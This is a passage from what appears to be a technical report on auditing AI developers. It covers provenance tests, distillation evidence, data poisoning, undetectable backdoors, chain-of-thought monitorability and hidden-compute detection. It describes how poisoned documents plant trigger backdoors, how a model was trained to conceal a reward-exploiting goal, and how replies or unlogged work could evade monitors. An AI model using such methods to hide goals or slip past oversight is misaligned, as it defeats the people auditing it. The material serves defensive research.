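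Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, small calculations whose results feed the next layer. Swapping two units in a layer, along with all their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Random starting weights favour no particular order of units, and standard training methods treat every unit alike. So if two models started from separate random weights, there is no reason to expect unit 17 of one to resemble unit 17 of the other. Unit 17 of a fine-tuned copy, however, usually still resembles unit 17 of the original model.

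The auditor pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether the paired units are in the same order. Four units have 24 possible orders, so two independent models would match perfectly by chance 1 time in 24, or about 4%. With eight units, the chance is 1 in 40,320. This probability is a p-value, the chance of a result at least as strong if the models were independent. It remains valid even if both developers used the same training data, because it depends only on the order of the units.

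Zhu and colleagues compared 21 models that share one architecture, which gave 210 pairs, and correctly identified all 69 related pairs. One model had been trained from its parent's weights on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train the parent. They also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, descends from Meta's Llama 2.

A thief can easily defeat the exact test by shuffling the hidden units, which doesn't change the model's replies. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second test for layers in which each unit has two sets of incoming weights. A thief must shuffle both sets in the same way, or the model stops working. The auditor matches the two models' units twice, once using each set of weights, and checks whether the two matchings agree. This test worked after shuffling and even after the researchers had retrained individual layers from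 scratch. Its results are not provably exact p-values, although they behaved like p-values on 141 pairs of unrelated models.

### Why a shuffled training order gives an exact test

An auditor can't compare weights when a model is available only through an API. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, instead use the original model's training record. Models memorize recent training data better than older data, and a faint trace of the full training order remains in the finished model. (A palimpsest is a parchment on which earlier writing shows through.) Fine-tuning weakens the trace but usually doesn't remove it.

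The developer takes a sample of its training texts and measures the likelihood the suspect model assigns to each one. It then calculates the correlation between these likelihoods and the order in which its own training run used the texts. If the suspect model descends from that run, texts used later should tend to have higher likelihoods.

The test is exact because the developer shuffled the data. Five texts can be shuffled into 120 orders. If the suspect model is unrelated to the developer's run, its likelihoods for the five texts don't depend on the shuffled order, so all 120 orders are equally probable. The real order then has a 1 in 120 chance of perfectly matching the ranking of the likelihoods. For more texts, the developer can reshuffle the list 999 times and count how many of the new orders correlate with the likelihoods at least as well as the real one. If none does, the p-value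 is 1 in 1,000.

The test requires no assumptions about the suspect model's architecture or data. Even a rival model trained on exactly the same documents would pass, because its training would have used them in a different order. This gives the test an advantage over comparing replies, where models trained independently on similar data can look more alike than a parent model and a model derived from it.

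The trace in any one text is tiny, and correlations were typically between 0.001 and 0.1. But with a million texts, an unrelated model's correlation would have a standard deviation of about 0.001, so a correlation of 0.01 would be ten standard deviations from zero. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 descendants of two families of open models and obtained p-values of about 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. Three of the weakest results came from small models that fine-tuning had badly damaged, so the test missed those only after they had lost much of their quality. The test used 100,000 tokens of queries for one family and 5 million for the other.

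They also found that the training record for one version of Pythia, a model researchers often use to study training, is false. That version is documented as trained on a dataset with duplicates removed, but its likelihoods followed the order of the dataset with duplicates, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

The test is exact only if the training order was random and chosen independently of the rival's model, which an outside auditor can't take for granted. A dishonest developer could wait until a rival releases a model, measure the likelihoods and then write down a training order that fits them. A committed manifest prevents this if the developer published a Merkle root over the ordered list before the rival's model existed. Randomness matters because a list that ran from difficult texts to easy ones would correlate with any competent model's likelihoods. Choi and colleagues' rule, which derives the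 order from a hash of the dataset, would stop the developer from choosing a convenient order.

With both safeguards, the auditor doesn't have to replay the training run. If the developer committed to a random order that it never used, unrelated models would still show no correlation, and the developer would only have made its own test useless. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that the developer disclose just part of the order, such as that of the Wikipedia articles. The parties should agree on the part before anyone runs the test, or the developer could try many parts and show the one that looks worst for the rival.

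The test is much weaker if the auditor has only published text and can't query the model that produced it. One version needed several hundred thousand tokens. Another worked with a few hundred, but the developer had to retrain the last part of its model several times on reshuffled data.

### Why membership inference rarely proves that a document was used

An author usually wants to know whether a model was trained on one particular book, so can't average test results over a million texts. The usual test, membership inference, checks whether the model predicts the book's text unusually well. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that this can't produce convincing evidence that a commercial model was trained on the book.

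A model that predicts the text of a novel unusually well may have been trained on it, but the novel may also be full of familiar phrases, or the training data may include reviews that quote it. To calculate the false-positive rate, which is how often a model that wasn't trained on the novel would do equally well, the auditor would have to train comparison models on the same data without the novel. The auditor doesn't have that data, and training even one such model would cost far too much. Nobody can therefore calculate the rate, and the developer can always call the result a coincidence.

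Researchers have tried easier comparisons. One tests the model on articles published after its training ended, which can't be in its training data. But these articles mention different events and years, so the model may do worse on them for that reason alone. Another compares a published article with its unpublished drafts. This fails because other websites quote and summarise the published version, and the model may have been trained on those pages.

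Membership inference tests often flag items that closely resemble the training data but were not in it. *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) had already described how a developer defending itself in court could exploit this weakness by running the auditor's own test on such items and showing how often it gets them wrong.

Choi and colleagues' memory test avoids the problem because the developer gives the auditor its checkpoints. These provide the missing comparison, a version of the model from just before it was trained on a given document.

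### Random markers and other exceptions

An author can get sound evidence without that help by planting something random before the developer collects the data. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit number to each article. There are a billion possible numbers. The publisher later measures how easily the model predicts each possible number after the article, and ranks them. If the model never trained on the marked article, the publisher's number could be anywhere in the ranking, so

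false-positive rate ≤ k / N

where N is the number of possibilities and k is the lowest rank that the publisher accepts as proof. A number among the top 1,000 out of a billion would be a one-in-a-million coincidence.

This works for the same reason as the shuffled training order. The publisher's random choice replaces the comparison model, because testing the model on the unused numbers shows how it treats markers it has never seen. The choice must be truly random, and the publisher must be able to prove which number it drew, which it could do by publishing a commitment to the numbers in advance. The method can't help with books already in circulation, and a model may fail to memorise a number it saw once. A developer could also filter such numbers out.

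Zhang and colleagues accept two other kinds of proof. The first is a watermark, a randomly chosen statistical pattern that an owner puts in the text and a test can later find in the model. The second is a long passage that the model reproduces word for word, which it could hardly do without having trained on that passage. This shows that the model learned the text but not where the developer got it, because the passage could have come from a copy on another website.

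These methods can show that a document was used in training, but not that it was left out. If a model shows no sign of a marker, the developer may still have trained it on the document without the model memorizing the marker.

### Evidence of distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of doing this. According to their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), the companies took billions of tokens from models such as Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok in millions of requests. The agencies call distillation a legitimate research technique in general, but say that these companies broke the US developers' terms of use and hid behind networks of resellers.

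The advisory links particular models, stating, for example, that Moonshot AI used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi-K3. It also states that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic didn't release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until that September. The agencies may have given the wrong end date, which dated request logs could confirm or rule out.

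An outsider could start checking such a claim by comparing the two models' replies. Strong similarity is a good reason to investigate, but it has several innocent explanations. Both models may have learned from the same web pages, and the web now contains a lot of text written by Claude and GPT. Similarity also can't show how much data a company took, which accounts it used, or whether it had permission.

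The weight test can't detect distillation, because a distilled model starts from its own random weights. Zhu and colleagues count such a model as independent of its teacher, so passing their test would not clear a Chinese developer of distillation. The training-order test might work in principle, since a teacher's replies carry some trace of its training. However, the descendants that Kuditipudi and colleagues tested were made by further training or by averaging the weights of several models, and both methods leave a much more direct trace.

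Random markers look more promising. The agencies already advise US developers to subtly change replies when they suspect distillation, to make the data less useful. A developer could include a different random marker for each suspicious account and commit to the list beforehand. If a rival's model later ranked one account's marker far above the unused alternatives, that would be strong evidence linking the account to the model. But the markers would also reach any customer the developer wrongly suspected, and they would provide no evidence about data taken before the scheme began.

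The accuser's API logs can show what an account asked, when, and what the model replied. They are more convincing if the accuser committed to them before the dispute. Connecting an account to a company is harder, since the agencies say that resellers hide who is behind the requests. The agencies therefore want AI developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare their data. Even a log that clearly identified the company would show only that it had received the replies.

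To show directly that the replies went into training, an auditor would need the accused developer's training manifest. If it lists synthetic data with hashes of short passages, the auditor can check those hashes against passages from the accuser's logs. A match would connect the manifest to the logs. If there is no match, the developer may be innocent, or it may have reworded the replies before training or left them out of the manifest.

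## The view that records cannot replace access to the model

An auditor could verify all of a developer's records and still not know whether the model would help someone build a weapon, or whether a secret phrase makes it drop its safeguards. This is true even if the manifest lists every training document, replays match to the last bit, and an enclave confirms which model is running. The developer may not know either, in which case it can't record the answers. Supporters of direct access conclude that auditors have to test the model, look inside it and question the people who built it.

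### What access adds

In early 2024, outside evaluators of leading models mostly had black-box access, meaning they could send inputs and read outputs. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) pointed out that such tests can reveal failures but cannot rule them out, because no finite set of prompts covers everything users might type. They wanted auditors to have white-box access as well, which includes the weights, activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. With gradients, an auditor can calculate which changes to a prompt make a forbidden reply more likely, instead of guessing. Fine-tuning on a few examples can bring back abilities that safety training had only suppressed.

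One example is a model that might flatter its users' political views. An auditor with black-box access can only collect suspicious replies. An auditor who can see the activations can train a classifier to predict from them whether the user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If no classifier can predict this, the model probably isn't adapting its answers to the user's politics. However, a capable model usually keeps track of what the user has just said, so few models would pass this test.

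Casper and colleagues wanted records as well as access to the model, and asked for the training data, code, documentation and internal test results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for any audit, because it gives concrete evidence about the system under audit. Black-box access gives that evidence as long as the provider serves the auditor the same model as everyone else.

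Developers worry that deeper access will lead to leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their own analyses through an interface that never releases the weights, or having them work at the developer's offices, as nuclear inspectors do at the facilities they check. The double-blind evaluation of Gemini protected both sides' secrets, but it was still a black-box test because the evaluators saw only the model's replies.

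*Frontier AI Auditing* gives the current version of the case, with four "AI Assurance Levels".

| Level | Typical access | What it can detect | What it can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Several model versions through an API, and a few internal documents, for weeks | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that take skill to elicit; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
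| 2 | Some model internals, samples of training logs and data, and staff interviews, for months | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Sophisticated fraud; faults in areas not sampled | $1 million or more |
| 3 | All models and training data, with cryptographic records, for years | Most concealment | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | All of this, plus hardware checks and unannounced visits, continuously | Deliberate deception | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

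Auditors start using cryptographic records of training only at level 3, and the records supplement access without replacing it. At level 4, auditors also use tamper-evident logs and attested hardware, take sample chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Interviews become important earlier, from level 2, when auditors ask staff in different departments how the company really makes decisions and compare the answers with its written policy. An engineer can tell them, for example, that the team had two days to do a month's testing, which a signed release checklist would not show.

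The paper recommends level 1 for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, it described level 1 as the peak of current practice. It estimated that level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if major investment began soon.

### 250 documents among millions

Data poisoning is a good test of how much a manifest can reveal, because the manifest may list every harmful document. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. Each document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then 400 to 900 random tokens. They wanted the models to write gibberish whenever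 the trigger appeared and behave normally otherwise.

The researchers compared the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a working backdoor. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents raised perplexity by more than 200 and made up 0.00016% of the tokens used to train a 13-billion-parameter model.

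Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training data. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker needs to control a fixed share, which would make large models harder to poison. The number also mattered more than the share when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

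A complete manifest would have listed all 250 documents with their hashes and sources, but the entries wouldn't have shown that the documents were poisoned. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the largest dataset contains 260 million documents, and an auditor who read 10,000 at random would have about a 1% chance of seeing a poisoned one. A filter could catch these documents because they contain so much gibberish, but an attacker with a different goal could write fluent text. Replay wouldn't help either, because ReplayAudit and similar schemes don't test honestly declared data for harm.

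Access to the model isn't an easy solution, because a poisoned model behaves normally until someone types the trigger. The danger may, however, be smaller than it appears from these figures. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the safety training that developers add after pretraining, and in one experiment further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. More complex behaviours might also take more documents to plant.

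### Traits hidden in lists of numbers

An auditor could at least recognise one of those poisoned documents by reading it. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described training data that looks harmless even on close reading. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, summarise the experiment:

1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
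2. They throw away every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it sometimes names the cat.

Nief and colleagues repeated this with 10,000 lists and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one setting, the share of replies that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%. But when the student had a system prompt during training and none during the test, the share was only 12.9%. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights instead of a LoRA adapter. They conclude that this is an unreliable way to pass on a trait.

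Other groups have found that models can pass on traits besides animal preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), students trained only on numbers from a teacher inclined to hack tried to hack in 58.3% of episodes of a test game. Researchers disagree about how closely the two models must be related. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that they don't need the same starting weights, training data or architecture. But *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of three animal preferences between an OLMo and a Qwen model in either direction. How much this matters for large commercial models is still unclear.

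A basic manifest would describe the data as lists of numbers, and an auditor would learn nothing from reading them. If a fuller manifest also recorded the generating model and its prompts, the auditor would find the instruction to love wolves. But if the teacher acquired the trait in its own training, the manifest would identify the teacher without revealing that anything was wrong with it. The auditor would then have to test the teacher or examine the student. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) offers a way to identify the student's acquired traits from the change in its weights, without the training data. It also cites earlier work that recovered a teacher's trait from the data.

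### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that some backdoors can escape any practical inspection, meaning that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can get any application approved by changing it slightly, such as by altering the last digits of the requested amount.

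The first of their two constructions uses a digital signature to defeat an auditor who can only query the model, and it works for any model. The backdoored model checks whether certain details of an application form a valid signature and, if they do, gives the answer the company wants. The auditor would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original.

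The second construction hides a backdoor from an auditor who has the weights, the training data and even the random numbers used in training. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, planting a pattern in them that serves as the key to the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that detecting the pattern would mean solving problems that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve, such as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions).

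That proof covers only two simple kinds of model: those based on random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer. It doesn't extend to the transformers behind today's chatbots. Goldwasser and colleagues also left open whether a backdoor of this second kind could survive further training.

A manifest for such a model could be entirely true, and an exact replay would match. But the theorem weakens the case for access at least as much as the case for records, because the auditor in it already has the weights and still can't find the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss adding random noise to each input during use, which can disrupt the tiny changes that trigger the backdoor but fails if the company has prepared for the noise. They also suggest controlling the random numbers used in training. The auditor could supply them, the developer could prove that it drew them properly,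 or several independent servers could generate them together. Choi and colleagues' rule for records could also prevent this backdoor, even though inspection can't detect it. The rule derives the starting weights from a hash of the dataset, and nobody knows how to give the output of a good hash function a hidden pattern.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, reaches a conclusion more favourable to inspection. It concerns attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on poisoned examples, which mark the inputs that should set off the backdoor. The training procedure has to learn from these examples which inputs are triggers, so an auditor with equally many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the same rule. If the rule were too hard for the auditor to learn, the model could not learn it either, and the attack would fail.

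Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and the auditor both succeeded when the trigger depended on a simple secret, and both did no better than chance when it depended on a cryptographically hard one. But the auditor first needs examples of the trigger, which access to the weights doesn't guarantee. In practice, these examples come from adversarial testing or from investigating an incident.

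### A valid certificate for an unreliable model

Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a committed model achieved a certain score, but the score may be a poor guide to how the model behaves in use. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, found that most existing security definitions for such certificates cover only a fixed set of audit data. By engineering the training data, they obtained a valid certificate of more than 99% accuracy for a model that scored below 30% on fresh samples of the same kind.

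Luck and colleagues propose stricter definitions to close this gap, so that a certificate reflects how the model will behave after the audit. They also provide a general protocol and prove that it meets them. As in zkLLMPoT, the auditor can keep the questions secret until the developer has committed to the weights. If the auditor also draws them at random, a standard bound limits how misleading the score can be:

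probability that the score is off by more than ε ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

where n is the number of questions. With 1,000 questions, there is less than a 2% chance that the score differs from the true accuracy by more than 5 percentage points, so a model that is right 30% of the time has practically no chance of scoring 99%.

This guarantee applies to typical questions. A backdoor whose trigger appears once in a billion requests would barely affect the model's true accuracy, and 1,000 random questions would almost certainly not include the trigger. To find rare failures, an auditor has to search for them deliberately, and gradients and activations make that search much more effective.

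### A log of answers is not a log of reasons

In the patient's dispute about two medicines, even a perfect inference log would show that the chatbot said "Yes" but not why. The chatbot might have confused one drug with another, or it might tend to agree with what worried users hope to hear. These errors would look the same in the log, but they would endanger different patients and need different fixes.

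Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the operator can log that text too. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures whether the text is readable and contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. It separates this from the question of whether the text reflects the reasoning the model actually used. A log could therefore contain a clear and complete argument that had little to do with how the model reached its answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists five conditions that must all hold before a monitor can rely on written reasoning, and proposes that developers disclose an indicator for each.

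These conditions are getting harder to meet. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) found that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Models increasingly solve hard problems without writing down any reasoning. According to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved in this way maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models.

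Part of the cause is ordinary progress in pretraining. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, found that models reason better without written steps when the base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Developers all want lower perplexity, so they are unlikely to avoid this side effect. The study also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text can make models better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for how easy a model is to monitor. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), by draganover, collects further evidence of the link between perplexity and reasoning without written steps. draganover wants every frontier developer to publish its own figures.

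OpenAI's March paper, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, offered some reassurance, but the company's November results weaken it. A better reason for hope is that developers may be able to train models to be easier to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its written reasoning is informative about its output. This stage improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning text had degraded. But text can predict an answer without having produced it, so an auditor would still want to run the model and examine its activations.

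### Investigating with a good record

*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides oversight into auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents. Defenders of records can concede that much of the auditing before release requires access to the model, but reply that investigating incidents depends on records. Once something has gone wrong, investigators know what to look for, and they can look for its cause if the training data is known and checkpoints were saved.

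Souly and colleagues relied on such records themselves. The open model Pythia comes with its code, data, checkpoints and optimizer states, so they could resume training from the halfway point and add poisoned documents to see what changed. An investigator could instead remove a suspected document and repeat that part of the run. Published datasets have also let outsiders find problems that the developers missed. Casper and colleagues cite audits that found hateful material and images of child abuse in widely used training sets.

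Investigators can also try to trace a reply back to the training text. OLMoTrace, a tool from the research institute Ai2, searches trillions of tokens in seconds to find long passages in a reply from one of the institute's open models that appear word for word in the training data. If the patient's chatbot were one of these models, the tool might find a forum post claiming that the two medicines are safe together. This would be a useful lead but not proof, because the model might have given the same answer without that post. The tool also misses paraphrases, and it needs the full text of the training data, not just a list of hashes.

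Training-data attribution tries to measure cause and effect more directly. In a simple version, the investigator loads a saved checkpoint and calculates two gradients, one for the model's error on a training document (g) and one for its error on the disputed reply (r). Training on the document moves the weights against g, so

change in error on the reply ≈ −(learning rate) × (g · r)

For a model with two weights, let g be (2, −1), r be (3, 1) and the learning rate 0.1. Then g · r = 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5, and the error on the reply falls by about 0.5, which means the document made the reply more likely. The document's total estimated influence is the sum of these changes over the checkpoints at which the model was trained on the document.

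The formula is an approximation that works best for small steps. The direct test is to retrain the model without the document and see whether the reply changes, but this is practical only for small models. For a frontier model, a high score is therefore a reason to examine a document more closely, but a weak basis for blaming its author.

The best-known test of whether auditors can find a model's hidden goal used both records and access to the model. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the goal using a mixture of behavioural tests, searches of the training data and interpretability tools that pick out concepts in a model's activations. The fourth team could only query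 the model and did not find the goal.

The result supports Casper and colleagues' claim that black-box access isn't enough, but it doesn't show whether the weights or the data mattered more, because the fourth team had neither. The exercise was also easier than a real audit in one respect, because Anthropic had planted the goal partly with documents that described the flaws, and auditors could find those documents by searching the training data. A goal that emerged by accident might leave no such documents. Four teams investigating one model are also too few to show how often auditors would find such a goal.

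## Whether anything was left out of the record

The six views differ over how to check a developer's records and over coverage, which is whether the developer recorded everything. An auditor can test a false entry against a replay, a proof or the model itself, but has nothing to test when an entry is missing.

### Four kinds of omission

1. **A training run.** The developer declares one model and trains a second on the same chips, or in a data centre the auditor has never heard of.
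2. **Earlier training of the starting weights.** The developer presents weights from an undeclared run as a fresh random start.
3. **A copy of the model in use.** The company logs every request to its public service, while a second copy without safeguards serves its own staff.
4. **Log entries.** The operator handles a conversation and never writes it down.

Hashes, replays and proofs all start from what the developer declared, so a truthful record of one training run passes every check even if the developer didn't declare a second run. Sampling more of the log doesn't help, because an auditor can't sample an entry that isn't there.

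### Receipts, counters and known starting weights

Users can expose missing log entries because they took part in the conversations. The operator could give each user a signed receipt with a running number and a hash of the exchange, and every evening publish the day's total and a Merkle root in a witnessed append-only log. Any user could then ask for proof that their conversation is in the tree. Deleting an entry would leave a gap in the numbers. If the operator closed the gap by using one number twice, an auditor who collected both receipts would have signed evidence of it.

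This works only if people keep their receipts and check them. If one user in a hundred does so, an operator that drops 300 conversations at random has a 95% chance of being caught, but one that drops a single conversation has a 1% chance. Detection is more likely in the cases that matter most, because someone injured after following a chatbot's advice has a strong reason to check. An auditor can also open ordinary accounts, send test requests and search for them in the log. This would catch an operator that drops entries indiscriminately, but not one that drops only the embarrassing ones.

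Baker and colleagues suggest in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that large customers keep their own logs and submit them when asked. They would exempt small customers because they think a large violation would require an impractical number of them to collude. Customer logs and receipts don't help when no outsider took part, as with a training run or a model that only the company's staff use. Chips that refuse to start unapproved software could be made to log such work automatically, but Baker and colleagues doubt that the security features of current AI chips are robust enough.

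A developer can rule out earlier training by committing to its data before training and following Choi and colleagues' rule for the starting weights. A model built on another model needs a chain of declared training runs that goes back to starting weights set this way.

A developer could make early commitments to five runs and later open only the one least likely to raise concerns. The auditor should therefore count the commitments and ask what happened to each one. This check won't reveal a run that the developer never committed to.

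### Adding up chip-hours

Even an undeclared run needs chips. An auditor who knows how many chips a cluster contains can compare what they could have done with what the developer says they did. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting, and one version uses this formula:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into arithmetic the model needs. It is always below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data.

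Suppose a cluster of 10,000 chips ran for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. Each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour. The developer declares a single training run of 9 × 10²⁴ operations.

| Assumed utilization | Chip-hours explained | Chip-hours unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 7.14 million | 0.06 million |
| 40% | 6.25 million | 0.95 million |
| 50% | 5.00 million | 2.20 million |

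The auditor can't use these figures to distinguish an honest developer that ran its chips at 35% utilization from a dishonest one that ran them at 50% and used the time saved for something else. At 50% utilization, 2.2 million chip-hours allow about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. That is enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on more than 9 trillion tokens, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token.

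Baker and colleagues report that utilization ranges from below 1% to around 90% depending on the kind of work, and that training commonly reaches about 50%. They want the auditor to assume a high but achievable figure, and perhaps to help honest developers reach it. The auditor also has to replay parts of the declared run, because a developer could hide a second run by overstating how much computation the first one used.

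### What power measurements add

Every operation uses energy, and an auditor can meter electricity without relying on the developer's software. The difficulty is that the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculate how much hidden work this uncertainty allows. Leaving out overheads such as cooling, their limit is

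hidden work ≤ declared work × (highest − lowest cost of a declared operation) / lowest cost of a hidden operation

Suppose an operator declares 100 operations, each using between 0.8 and 1 unit of energy. The auditor has to accept a reading of 100 units. If the declared work really used only 80, the remaining 20 units are enough for 40 hidden operations at 0.5 units each, provided they fit into the machine's free time.

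Kimpson and colleagues found that, in the worst case, a power meter on NVIDIA A100 chips can't rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. With the tightest restrictions they considered, which include rerunning the declared work under the observed conditions, the figure fell to 0.059. If that held for the cluster above, about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations could still be hidden. The calculation also assumes that the declared work took place.

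The pattern of the current over time may reveal more than the total. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of current with a sensor clamped to the supply of one H200 chip. Kimpson built a detector from recordings of permitted work alone, so it needed no examples of cheating. It caught all 188 episodes in which training alternated with declared inference, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 27,000 a day, so an auditor would need a much lower rate or an easy way to dismiss false alarms.

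The detector's accuracy depends on its reference recordings. If they omit a permitted kind of work, the detector raises constant alarms and the auditor notices the mistake. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector can later miss hidden training, with no alarm to reveal the mistake. Kimpson used a small model on a single chip and did not test an operator who adapts to the detector. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) considers a single meter for a whole facility, which would be far easier to install than a sensor on every chip.

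None of this covers a data centre that the auditor doesn't know about. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) looks for such sites by accounting for the electricity on a national grid, but excludes sites that generate their own power. Baker and colleagues also propose tracking samples of AI chips from the factory to their destruction, to prevent anyone from assembling a large hidden cluster.

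### Hashing everything that enters or leaves

A hidden training run is of little use to a company if the results can't leave the building. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, therefore propose a gateway on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. It would work as follows:

1. The gateway overwrites the parts of each network packet that could carry a hidden message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing reveals little.
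2. It hashes the contents of the packets in groups and sends the auditor only the hashes.
3. The operator stores the data behind the hashes.
4. Later, the auditor picks hashes at random. The operator sends the matching data to an isolated facility, which hashes the data again and replays the work that supposedly produced them.

Each side has its own processor and monitors the other's through optical splitters, simple glass parts that copy the light in a fibre, so the two sides don't have to trust a shared processor. The operator gets a copy of everything the gateway sends to the auditor and can confirm that it contains only correct hashes. To generate the random values for the first step, each side commits to a number before either reveals one, and the gateway combines the two, so neither side can choose the result.

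The gateway improves coverage because the auditor no longer samples from a list the operator wrote. If the operator answers a customer and never logs the conversation, the auditor still holds a hash of the traffic. When the auditor picks that hash, the operator must produce the conversation or fail the check. The same applies to traffic from a second copy of the model that serves outside customers from the monitored site, and to the weights of a secretly trained model when they leave the site.

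Random checks work here as they do for inference logs. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, the operator has misreported 0.1% of the records, so each check misses the problem with probability 0.999. The chance that 3,200 checks find at least one false record is

1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.041 = 0.959

or about 96%. But 0.1% of a billion records is a million, and an operator with only ten false records among that billion would almost certainly pass.

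Storing the data looks affordable. For 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second, Cankaya and colleagues estimate at most 1,260 petabytes of data a year, which would need about €22.5 million worth of hard drives. They estimate that this is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

The replies themselves are a bigger problem, because an operator could hide information in them if the replay tolerates small rounding differences. The information would be encoded in the choice between words with almost equal probabilities. At an estimated 0.1 bits per token, a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exact replay would prevent most of this leakage, so good coverage depends partly on deterministic inference.

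The design also assumes that guards and sensors rule out every other route, including radio signals and messages sent over power lines. It doesn't limit incoming hidden messages, and the gateway can't stop hidden work whose useful result is only a few bits long. The complete device has yet to be built and tested. Cankaya and colleagues, who proposed the design, expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

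### Three plans for agreements between states

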